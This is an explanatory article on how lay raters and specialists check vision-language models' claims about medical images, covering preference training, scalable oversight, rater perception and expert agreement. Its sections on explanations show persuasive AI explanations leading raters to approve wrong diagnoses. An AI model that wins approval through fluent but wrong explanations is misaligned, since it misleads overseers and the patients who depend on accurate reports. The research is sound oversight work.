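# Checking AI claims about specialist images: what lay raters and experts can verify

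## What does checking a claim about an image involve, and why does model training depend on it?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asked about a chest X-ray, it writes a description, often with a diagnosis. People also ask these models about microscope slides, satellite scenes, charts in research papers and photographs of mushrooms. The answers contain many visual claims, which are statements whose truth depends on what the image shows. To train a model to get these claims right, developers need somebody to check them. That person is often a lay rater, someone a company pays to judge model outputs who has no training in the field the image comes from. A specialist, such as a radiologist or a taxonomist, could check more of the answer, but costs far more and usually has other work.

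### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Human judgement is used mostly in the later part of training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly released models, describes a typical sequence: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then distillation from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automated system must score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

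One common source of training data is the preference comparison, in which a rater looks at an image, a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *MM-RLHF* how they built a general-purpose dataset this way. More than 50 annotators, supervised by eight experts in multimodal research, spent two months on about 30,000 questions and produced over 120,000 ranked pairs. They scored each answer for helpfulness, ethics and "faithfulness", which is whether it correctly describes the objects, attributes and relationships in the image. Questions that called for a long description took them over eight minutes each on average. When all the answers were equally bad, the annotators wrote a correct one themselves. This works well for a street scene, but a lay rater lacks the knowledge to write a correct answer about a slide of kidney tissue.

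The pairs then train a reward model, whose output is a single number scoring an answer. In the standard recipe that Zhang and colleagues set out, developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts words with a part that outputs a number r, and adjust it to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. Equal scores give 0.69, and a preferred answer two points behind gives 2.13, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other one's down. The formula's only information about correctness is which answer the rater preferred. If the rater picked the answer with the invented fracture, training pushes the reward model to score invented fractures higher.

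In the last stage, the reward model scores new answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the vision-language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the vision-language model directly from the pairs. It depends on the pairs just as much, and *CheXPO* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, points out that noisy pairs risk a worse model.

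Some developers avoid using raters. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, judged the cost of collecting radiologists' preferences at scale "prohibitive". They had a model write four reports for each chest radiograph, used an automatic metric to score each one against the radiologist's original clinical report, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring reports as a pair. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model without human preference labels by teaching it to score a caption from the web above an altered copy. Two versions trained on different halves of the alterations tied on the usual benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucination, meaning content that the image does not support. These methods cut the cost, but they rely on whoever wrote the clinical report or the caption to do the checking that a rater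 would have done.

Paid raters also still work on frontier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection" and other tasks, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company documents. The passage does not mention images.

### Specialist images as a case of scalable oversight

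*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that human feedback can keep steering AI systems only if it stays accurate even when those systems match or exceed experts. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a model on tasks where the supervisor cannot judge the output unaided. Much of the writing on it concerns future systems that surpass every human, but a lay rater looking at a radiograph already faces a version of this problem, even if the model is not superhuman.

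These images are useful for research because specialists can check claims about them better than lay raters can. Researchers can give a lay rater some form of help and measure how far the rater's verdicts move towards a specialist's. This is close to a design called sandwiching, in which a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match a stronger group, and the model's own ability is somewhere between the two. Kenton and colleagues replaced the strong group with fixed answer keys and the weak group with weaker language models. With medical images, the answer key is less reliable because specialists disagree on a fair share of them.

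It is less clear how far results on images would apply to other tasks, such as judging a long mathematical proof. Lay raters struggle with radiographs partly because they haven't been trained to see what the images show, and judging a proof takes different skills.

### Four steps, and how each one fails

To check a visual claim, a person must find the relevant region of the image, recognise what is there, interpret it, and compare the result with the model's sentence. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides a radiologist's work into detection, recognition, discrimination and diagnosis, which the first three steps roughly follow. The fourth step applies only to checking someone else's statement.

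Finding the region is already hard. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment that tracked clinicians' eyes while they searched chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. In about 30% of the misses, the clinicians never looked directly at the nodule. Untrained people lack some of the guidance that experts have. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* describes a test in which researchers briefly flashed a radiograph with a nodule on one side before an unrelated visual task. The nodule shifted the radiologists' attention but not that of untrained controls. A model's sentence can help a rater by giving a location, such as "in the right lower lung". If the model leaves out a finding, the rater has to search the whole image for it.

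People can look directly at an abnormality and still not recognize it. In the preprint *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) asked nine untrained adults, 11 radiology residents and six attending radiologists to find the nodule in each of 148 chest radiographs. Participants had unlimited time and knew that each image contained exactly one nodule. The nine people in the lowest-accuracy group, which the preprint equates with having no training, found fewer than a quarter of the nodules. They struggled even with nodules that a panel of radiologists had rated "obvious", and tended to guess after about eight seconds however hard the image was. The sample is small, but the task was easier than a rater's in one respect, because a rater does not know in advance whether there is something to find.

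Radiologists' advantage over laypeople seems to come from knowing radiographs rather than from sharper eyesight. Waite and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople did about as well as radiologists at finding Waldo in crowded children's book drawings. Experts can also miss what they don't expect to see. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules. Twenty of them failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the final scan, though eye tracking confirmed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

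The next step is interpretation. In the chest-film experiment, about 45% of the misses were decision errors, in which the reader's gaze rested on the nodule but the reader did not report it. Another 25% were brief looks, which the researchers counted as failures of recognition. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the dividing line at 600 milliseconds of gaze. These proportions are rough, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others and a single cut-off will misclassify some misses. They also vary with the kind of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports few decision errors in one study of lung cancer screening by CT. Lay raters face a more basic difficulty. A whitish patch on a chest film may be infection, fluid, a collapsed piece of lung or a shadow from overlying tissue, and thoracic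 radiologists in the United States learn to tell these apart during what is usually ten years of medical school and hospital training.

Even the final comparison, which looks clerical, can go wrong. Chest radiographs are conventionally displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the patient's right lung is on the left of the screen. A rater who doesn't know this may see a patch on the left, read that it is in the right lung, and mark a true sentence false.

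Experts do not always follow these steps in order. Wu and Wolfe describe a study in which radiologists saw a mammogram for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when asked to mark the suspicious spot. A specialist can therefore have a sound impression without being able to point to a region that a lay colleague could check.

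### A five-sentence answer about a chest radiograph

Suppose that a model receives a chest radiograph from a hospital patient and writes the five sentences below.

| Sentence in the model's answer | Who could check it | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "This is a frontal radiograph of the chest." | A lay rater for the body part; for the view, a lay rater with an example image | The image itself; the examination record |
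| 2. "A breathing tube is in place." | A lay rater may see that there is a tube; a specialist can say which kind | The tube's course on the image; the ward's notes |
| 3. "There is a faint opacity in the lower right lung." | A specialist, and another specialist may disagree | The image at full resolution; earlier films; a CT scan |
| 4. "The opacity is pneumonia." | A specialist who also knows the patient's condition | Symptoms, laboratory tests, the course of the illness |
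| 5. "The patient should have a repeat radiograph in six weeks." | A clinician | Medical guidelines, together with the answer to sentence 4 |

An opacity is an area that looks whiter than the lung around it because fewer X-rays passed through. Sentence 3 is the most purely visual of the five claims and probably the hardest for a lay rater to check. The rater may see nothing there, or may see several equally white patches that are ribs and blood vessels. Sentence 4 goes beyond the image, since a radiologist with only the film can call pneumonia likely but cannot confirm it. Sentence 5 is advice. A rater could confirm that it follows a guideline on repeat imaging after pneumonia, but it would still be misplaced if the patient did not have pneumonia.

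A second answer might have the same first two sentences as this one but then report clear lungs. A lay rater can confirm the chest and the tube in both answers, but has little basis for judging whether there is an opacity. The rater may choose an answer for its extra detail or confident tone. The reward model receives only one preference for the whole answer, so the claim about the opacity is rewarded or penalized along with the others, even though nobody has checked it.

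### Why looking it up seldom works

Many independent written sources give the boiling point of ethanol or the date of a treaty, so a rater with a search engine can often settle a claim about either without being a chemist or a historian. Oversight experiments on text make use of this. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, the judge could not see the article, but the models could quote from it, and a tool verified that each quotation appeared in the article.

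Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, applied a similar set-up to questions about images, where the quotations were not available. Their judge was a text-only model that relied on the arguments of two models that could see the image and on their descriptions of it, which somebody would also have to check.

Cropping an image or drawing a box around the relevant spot is the closest equivalent to quoting text, and it helps with the first of the four steps. But a rater who has never learned what opacities look like will still see only a grey smudge, whereas anyone who can read can make some sense of a quoted sentence. A textbook explains how pneumonia usually appears but contains nothing about this patient's lung. A hospital archive may hold a written report on this radiograph, which the rater can consult if they have access. Text can't always be checked by looking something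 up either. For example, nobody can look up whether a new mathematical argument is right.

### Agreement, accuracy and truth

Any study of who can check these claims needs a reference standard, meaning the answer it treats as correct. This may be a biopsy result, a panel's verdict or an earlier report. Hein and colleagues used a single radiologist's report for each examination.

Agreement means that two readers reach the same conclusion, even if both are wrong. Accuracy is how often a reader matches the reference standard. Truth is what is actually in the patient's body, on the ground or in the specimen. If two radiologists call the opacity pneumonia and the stored report does too, agreement is perfect and accuracy is 100%, even if the patient has a collapsed segment of lung. On a test of 100 yes-or-no cases whose reference standard is wrong on ten, a reader who got every case right would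 score 90%, while one who made the same ten mistakes and got the rest right would score 100%.

The most quoted error rate in radiology is about 33%, for films that contain an abnormality. Waite and colleagues trace it to a study that compared radiologists' readings with the consensus of a group of experts, and they note that the field defines errors by expert opinion. The 33% therefore measures how often the radiologists disagreed with that consensus. It is probably a decent guide to how often the radiologists were wrong, as long as the consensus was mostly right.

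Sometimes the correct answer is known only later. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists briefly viewed mammograms taken three years before the women developed overt signs of cancer. The images contained no localised lesion, yet the radiologists could identify them as abnormal at better than chance. If the reference standard recorded only visible lesions, those judgements would count as false alarms.

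## What can a lay rater verify in a specialist image?

A lay rater can catch some false claims about a radiograph without knowing any anatomy. Most adults will notice if the model describes a knee when the picture shows a chest, describes an image that the user forgot to attach, or counts three screws in a bone where there are plainly two. They can also catch contradictions in the text without seeing the image. If an answer reports no fracture and then recommends a cast for the fracture, at least one of those statements is wrong, though the rater may not know which. Lay raters have more trouble checking faint findings, diagnoses, and statements that something is absent.

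### Errors that people can probably see without training

Vision-language models make crude errors. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) measures them with a benchmark of 1,880 tasks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine medical images. In most grids one panel does not belong, for example because it shows a different body part, comes from a different type of scanner or has the wrong orientation. In the other 705 tasks all the panels match, and the correct response is that nothing is wrong. In some versions of the task the model has to find the odd panel, and in others it has to say what is wrong with a specified panel.

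The best of 17 models averaged 63.2%. Many flagged problems that weren't there. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, was right on 68.9% of the tasks with an odd panel but only 2.9% of those without one. The 17 include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but no 2026 flagship models, so these scores may understate what current systems can do.

The human baseline is less informative because Khan and colleagues report an average of 88.4% for a "human expert" without saying who this was or how many people and tasks the figure covers. Four of the five scores behind that average match whole numbers of correct answers out of 28, so the sample may have been small. They report no lay baseline.

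Lay raters would probably still do well on much of this benchmark. They could easily spot a brain image among chest images, for example. A chest film flipped left to right would be harder, because it looks normal to a viewer who doesn't know which side the heart should be on. The grid also makes the task easier than a rater's usual work, because the matching panels show what the odd one should have looked like, whereas a rater usually has one film and one answer, with no other images for comparison.

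### Findings, absences and diagnoses

In the experiment by Alexander and colleagues, the least accurate participants missed most nodules. A lay rater who did the same would presumably accept "no nodule" on most films that have one. Training raters and pooling their answers might change this, but a single untrained rater's approval of such a claim is very weak evidence that it is correct.

Skin should be easier for laypeople to judge, since they have looked at it all their lives. Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a study of 2,345 laypeople by their employer, Google. Participants saw photographs and a medical history, imagined that the case was their own, and tried to name the condition. Of those who used their usual search tools, 8% gave a name that matched the dermatologists' list of possible diagnoses. In a second group,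 which used a prototype AI tool that showed three to seven possible conditions with textbook pictures and descriptions, 23% did.

The third group used the same tool, but its suggestions were really the diagnoses of a panel of dermatologists. Only 36% of this group named a matching condition. Sayres and Liu counted a refusal to guess as a failure, so some of the others may have declined to guess rather than guessed wrong. Still, most people did not settle on one of the specialists' answers, even with those answers on the screen.

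Participants' choice of what to do next was harder to improve. With their usual search tools, 60% chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment. The dermatologists' suggestions raised this to 63.5%, and the AI's suggestions made no statistically significant difference. The tool gave general information on treatment, so a participant who had correctly identified a rash could still misjudge how serious the particular case was.

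### Understanding a description and checking it

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary, which a model can fix by writing in plain language. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 122,789 medical images with a specialist caption and a lay one. A language model wrote the lay captions by rewriting the specialist ones, for instance changing "edema" to "swelling (edema)", and a model from a different family compared each draft with the image. Some of the specialist captions also came from AI models, so an "expert" caption is written in specialist language but may not have been written by an expert.

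Plain wording lets a rater understand what the model is claiming. It doesn't help the rater see the swelling on an MRI scan.

Clear writing can still be factually wrong. Jang and colleagues tested 33 models on writing lay descriptions and used a small AI evaluator to score the results out of 100. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.2 for readability and 55.3 for factual correctness, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B scored 44.3 and 61.7. A rater who could judge only readability would tend to prefer Qwen3-VL-32B, even though it made more factual errors by this measure. The evaluator learned its scoring from a larger AI model, so its scores are a rough guide to how specialists would rate the descriptions.

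In the much smaller human evaluation, two radiologists, with three and seven years of experience, and two undergraduates from outside medicine rated 100 samples on five-point scales. The radiologists gave the lay captions 4.02 for factual correctness, the lowest of their four ratings. The undergraduates gave them 4.73 for understandability and 4.39 for trustworthiness. Jang and colleagues conclude that patients may feel they have fully understood a text that is not quite accurate.

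That is plausible, but four raters provide very little evidence about it. Using 100 samples reduces the influence of any one caption, but the scores still depend on which raters were chosen. Another pair of undergraduates might have been half a point harsher throughout. The two groups also answered different questions. Nobody asked the undergraduates whether the captions were true, so the difference between 4.39 and 4.02 does not measure how much lay judgements of accuracy differ from specialist ones.

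The undergraduates agreed with each other more closely about trustworthiness (kappa 0.76) than the radiologists did about factual correctness (kappa 0.50). A developer who treated agreement as a sign of good data would therefore have favoured the undergraduates' impressions over the radiologists' judgments of fact.

### How laypeople respond to an AI's verdict on an image

Researchers have run direct experiments with images, mostly of skin. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged every photograph twice, once with an AI's verdict and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12.

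Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The AI alone scored 83.3%, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

Each participant saw the verdict in one of four forms. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What came with the AI's verdict | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
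|---|---|---|
| A confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of influential areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation by GPT-4V, a vision-language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The forms of explanation that helped most when the AI was right (first column) also did the most harm when it was wrong (second column). We would expect this if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. If an explanation had helped people check the verdict, it should have increased the gain and reduced the loss. The written explanation still came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the AI had been right only half the time and the effects had stayed the same, the written explanation would have lowered accuracy by almost four points.

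Following a good AI may be sensible for someone using the tool on their own mole. But the developer wants a rater's judgement to depend on whether the answer is true, and a rater who follows the model's explanation will approve true and false answers alike.

The explanations were persuasive even when three dermatologists had given them low scores for correctness and informativeness. When the AI's verdict was right, low-quality written explanations still swayed participants more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about this research, that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

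Most of the misleading explanations described features that were really in the image. In one case the AI had mistaken an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and its explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A conscientious lay rater could compare that sentence with the photograph, find that it fits, and approve a wrong diagnosis. To catch the error, the rater would need to know that benign moles can also be asymmetrical, and how much weight the sign deserves in this case.

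Xu and colleagues suspect that fluent prose makes people feel they have understood. Their experiment can't separate fluency from other differences between a paragraph and a heat map, such as length or confident wording, and they acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. They also found that participants who were wrong whenever the AI was wrong had been less accurate on their own, at 65.8% against 72.5% for everyone else. Some of that difference may come from how this group was defined, because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts and a weak participant could easily misjudge both photographs without deferring to the AI. In a parallel experiment on a harder task, wrong verdicts barely affected primary care physicians, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so they had little accuracy to lose.

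### Rating the answer directly

A rater's job is closer to the task in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 adults in the United Kingdom each assessed 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants first learned a standard checklist for recognising skin cancer. For each prediction, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The people who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

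The average ratings on the three questions were 70, 70 and 72, and the correlations between the ratings were 0.87 to 0.93, so asking three questions gave little more information than asking one. The same could happen with rating forms that ask separately about helpfulness and faithfulness, as the MM-RLHF form did. Raters who can't check the image may record the same general impression under both headings.

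Ventura and colleagues found no sign that people became better at matching their trust to the AI's performance over the 15 cases. But participants never learned which predictions were correct, and it is hard to see how they could have improved without knowing. Practice may likewise only make raters faster if they label specialist images without feedback.

Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, which differed in quality. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in participants' trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in how far those ratings fell from the AI's actual performance. Ventura and colleagues take the 31% as a sign that participants noticed the differences in quality, but much of it could arise even if no one did. If every participant had answered 70 every time, the distance from actual performance would have depended entirely on the set.

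Evidence about tone is mixed and comes mainly from written medical advice without images. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In *But it sounded confident*, however, participants often recognised inaccurate advice about symptoms, and accuracy affected their trust more than anything else. Rewriting the advice in a tentative style made little difference, since people tended to find it confident either way. Perhaps the symptom scenarios were familiar enough for people to use what they already knew. Few laypeople know as much about radiographs or tissue slides, so the first result is probably the better guide to how they would rate answers about those.

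### Who rates, and whether they may decline

Whether these weaknesses affect a trained model depends partly on whom developers recruit as raters and what the rating form allows. The experts who supervised the MM-RLHF annotators specialised in multimodal research, which would not qualify them to settle a dispute about a biopsy.

Letting raters answer "cannot judge" could matter as much as recruitment. In the Google study, only 41% of the people using ordinary search tools were willing to name a condition. The rest declined, which was reasonable given how few of the guesses were right. A form that accepts only "answer A" or "answer B" would have forced them to choose, and their choices would have been indistinguishable from everyone else's in the training data.

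Developers can also divide the questions between specialists and lay raters. Jang and colleagues asked radiologists about factual correctness and completeness, and asked undergraduates whether the captions were understandable and helpful. Lay raters could make crude checks too, such as whether the answer describes the right body part or contradicts itself. Specialists would still have to check the findings, including any the model left out.

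## How far do specialists agree with one another?

A developer who sends every finding to a specialist still has to ask whether a second specialist would agree. Specialists usually agree about an enlarged heart on a chest radiograph, but they often disagree about pneumonia on the same film or a borderline mole under the microscope. The usual statistic for measuring agreement, kappa, has to be interpreted with care.

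### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose that two radiologists read the same 100 chest radiographs, and each says whether there is an opacity.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Reader A: no | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 films, so raw agreement is 85%. Much of that would happen anyway. Reader A says yes to 18% of the films and reader B to 17%. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to about 3% of the films (0.18 × 0.17) and both would say no to about 68% (0.82 × 0.83), which makes 71% agreement by chance. Kappa measures how far the readers got from there towards perfect agreement:

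kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the readers agreed less often than they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for more than two readers. Researchers often call values between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but these cut-offs are only a convention.

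Kappa also depends on how common the finding is. Suppose the readers still split on 15 films, but both say yes to 42 and no to 43. Chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.70. If they both say yes to only two films and no to 83, kappa falls to 0.13. Raw agreement is 85% every time, but the low kappa would be useful to a developer because it reflects how rarely the readers agreed that an opacity was present. At least one of them reported an opacity on 17 films, and both reported one on only two.

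*Towards a New Standard*, a study of breast tissue examined during surgery, probably shows how kappa can be lower when one answer is rare, even if agreement is high. Two pathologists agreed on whether tumour was present in 97.3% of 146 evaluations, for a kappa of 0.942. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for examination 98.6% of the time, but that kappa was only 0.651. The last two figures imply that only about 2% of the answers were in the rarer category, presumably "unsuitable".

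### Chest radiographs

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries as they talked through chest X-rays. Of these readers, 222 were fully qualified and the rest were residents and fellows. To measure agreement, the researchers took the 22,712 images with two or more readers (47,297 readings in total) and sorted the findings each reader mentioned into 14 standard categories. The table shows eight of these categories. Its last column shows how often a reader named the finding when the hospital's original report listed it.

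| Finding | Kappa between readers | Match with original report |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| Support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers) | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 46.8% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |
| Other pleural findings | 0.23 | 20.2% |

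In the five-sentence answer discussed earlier, the model reported a breathing tube, an opacity and pneumonia. Kappa for the corresponding categories is 0.78, 0.44 and 0.30, respectively. A single radiologist's judgment is therefore fairly safe to use as a label for the tube but not for the pneumonia.

Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague labels. They rule out rarity as the explanation because readers agreed fairly well on fractures, which are also rare in their data but look distinctive. "Other pleural findings" is a catch-all for thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining, which readers tend to name individually. The only finding the researchers list under this label is pleural thickening, so if a reader said "plaque", that answer may not have been counted under it.

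That argument is convincing for the catch-all label but weaker for pneumonia. The meaning of "pneumonia" is clear enough, but two radiologists who agree on it could still disagree about a case because an X-ray alone can't confirm the diagnosis. The researchers could have tested their explanation by merging overlapping labels and recalculating kappa, but they don't report doing so.

The readings were also not fully independent. Readers could open the image's original report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes. Two readers who consulted the same report would tend to agree more, so kappas might have been lower if readers had not had access to it.

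Many readers did not simply follow the original reports. They named only 55.4% of the pneumothoraces listed there, although they agreed with one another almost perfectly about that finding. Readers can agree by leaving out the same pneumothorax. For lung opacity, they agreed with one another much less but matched the reports better. If the original reports were right, using kappa, a measure of agreement, to judge accuracy would rank these two findings in the wrong order.

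But the original reports may have been wrong. Each was one radiologist's reading, and the fully qualified radiologists in the study matched the reports less often (61.4%) than any group of trainees did. If the reports were correct, the most experienced readers were the least accurate. It is at least as likely that they were more willing to depart from a report they disagreed with.

Sharma and colleagues also report disagreement rates that are hard to reconcile with the kappas of 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.30 for pneumonia. On a held-out set of 300 images, the average disagreement rate was 37.6% for pneumothorax, slightly higher than the 32.6% for pneumonia. They may have calculated these rates only on images where someone had reported the finding, but they don't say so. The 0.92 deserves some caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

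### Biopsies and moles

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, and doctors often treat their diagnosis as final. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists read 60 breast biopsies each and choose one of four diagnoses: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Their answers matched an expert panel's diagnosis in 5,194 of 6,900 readings, or 75.3%.

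The pathologists disagreed with the panel most often about atypia. The review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports that they called it DCIS 17.1% of the time, and Jensen (2015), in a summary for clinicians, that they gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of cases. They therefore agreed with the panel in slightly under half of cases. They mistook benign tissue for DCIS only 2.22% of the time.

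The panel's three experts independently reached the same diagnosis for 75% of the biopsies (HealthDay, 2015) and settled the rest by discussion. Unanimity among three people is a harder test than one person matching a panel, so the experts may still have been more consistent than the other pathologists. If three readers each matched the final diagnosis 91% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would be unanimous on about 75% of slides.

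Many pathologists resented the JAMA study. It does not quite show that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong, although it seemed to suggest this, according to *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, an article in the laboratory trade magazine CLP. The study's 240 biopsies included many borderline cases. The experts marked 428 regions that supported their diagnoses, and *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* puts 290 of those regions under atypia or DCIS. A hospital with mostly clear-cut biopsies would see fewer disagreements.

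Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, sent eight expert pathologists digital slides of 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. The pathologists, whose median experience was 34 years, classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (which has not yet grown into the deeper skin), an ordinary mole or something else. All eight gave the same diagnosis for 424 lesions (53.5%). Overall kappa was 0.70, which implies that any two of them agreed on roughly 80% of the lesions.

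For non-invasive melanoma, kappa was only 0.43. All eight experts agreed on just 10 of the 73 lesions that ended up in this category. One expert gave the diagnosis to 4.7% of the 792 lesions in the study, and another gave it to 18.6%. Random error is unlikely to produce a fourfold gap over that many lesions, so the experts probably used different thresholds for the diagnosis. They might have agreed more if they had had the special stains that pathologists often order for difficult cases.

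A specialist can also disagree with their own earlier reading, which limits how closely anyone else can agree with them. Elmore's group later set up the M-Path project to measure this. According to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, each pathologist read a set of 48 skin biopsies, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma, and read the same glass slides again at least eight months later. The review *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes significant variation between pathologists and between repeat readings by the same pathologist. Diagnoses at the benign and invasive ends of the range are the most repeatable. Haggenmüller and colleagues cite three earlier studies, including one that Elmore's group published in 2017, in which disagreement over whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole ranged from 17.2% to 26.0%. They report no repeat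 readings from their own experts, so their kappas can't distinguish disagreement caused by inconsistent readings from disagreement caused by different standards.

Dermatologists make similar judgements before the lesion is removed, using a lighted magnifier called a dermoscope. *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ* describes a test in which seven observers judged whether each of 184 melanomas was invasive. Individual observers matched the pathology report on 67.4% to 76.1% of them. Since 110 of the melanomas were invasive, someone who always answered "invasive" would have scored about 60%. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been the pathologist's, because expert pathologists often disagree about non-invasive melanoma.

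Specialists may have some idea of which of their judgements others would dispute. The dermatologists who first saw the German lesions rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the expert panel later disagreed with 18.4% of the diagnoses rated 5 and 41.3% of those rated 3. Radiologists' choice of words was much less informative in CheXthought. The reader sounded confident and matched the original report, or hedged and departed from it, in only 54.3% of readings. The two measures differ in several ways, but a developer would probably learn more about how sure a specialist is by asking for a rating than by looking for words like "likely".

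### Judging a written report

The specialists discussed so far were labelling images. Checking a model's answer is a different task because the specialist starts from a finished text and decides what to change. Two radiologists might give a film the same label and still disagree about whether a sentence about it is wrong enough to correct.

Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one behind CheXthought, measured this kind of agreement in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. They were testing MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic that drafts chest X-ray reports. Nine radiologists, six senior and three in training, reviewed 600 examinations, each with the original radiologist's report and one by MAIRA-X. Each report was reviewed by two senior radiologists and one trainee, who did not know which of the two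 it was. They corrected or deleted wrong sentences, added missing ones, and marked each error as critical or minor. They then scored the report 1 if it had a critical error, 2 if it had only minor ones and 3 if it was acceptable.

Agreement on these scores, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.44. Sharma and colleagues call this moderate, which is generous because W, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance. With three reviewers, completely unrelated scores would give a W of about 0.33. In the standard formula, a W of 0.44 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16 between two reviewers' rankings.

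They agreed even less on where the errors were.

| | MAIRA-X reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged by at least one of three reviewers | 369 | 302 |
| Errors flagged by more than one | 74 (20%) | 44 (15%) |

The 20% is a share of only the flagged errors. Reviewers accepted 97.4% of the sentences in MAIRA-X's reports, so they agreed about most of the text. As with the rare opacity, agreement looks high overall but low among the cases where someone saw a problem. The figures imply that the average reviewer flagged only 40 to 47% of the errors that the three flagged in total, so a single review per report would have missed more than half of them.

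Even the 20% figure overstates how much the reviewers agreed. The researchers counted two reviewers as agreeing if they had changed the same sentence, whatever they changed it to, or if both had added something to the same report. In one case counted as agreement, one reviewer added a healed fracture of the upper arm and another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm. In another, two reviewers marked a critical error in the reported position of a catheter tip but placed the tip in different veins, while the third accepted the sentence unchanged.

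When only one of three reviewers flags an error, it is unclear whether the other two missed it or the first was wrong. For example, one radiologist reviewing an original report added that the shape of the heart's edge raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. The other two made no changes. A majority vote would discard that correction, which would be a serious mistake if the first radiologist was right.

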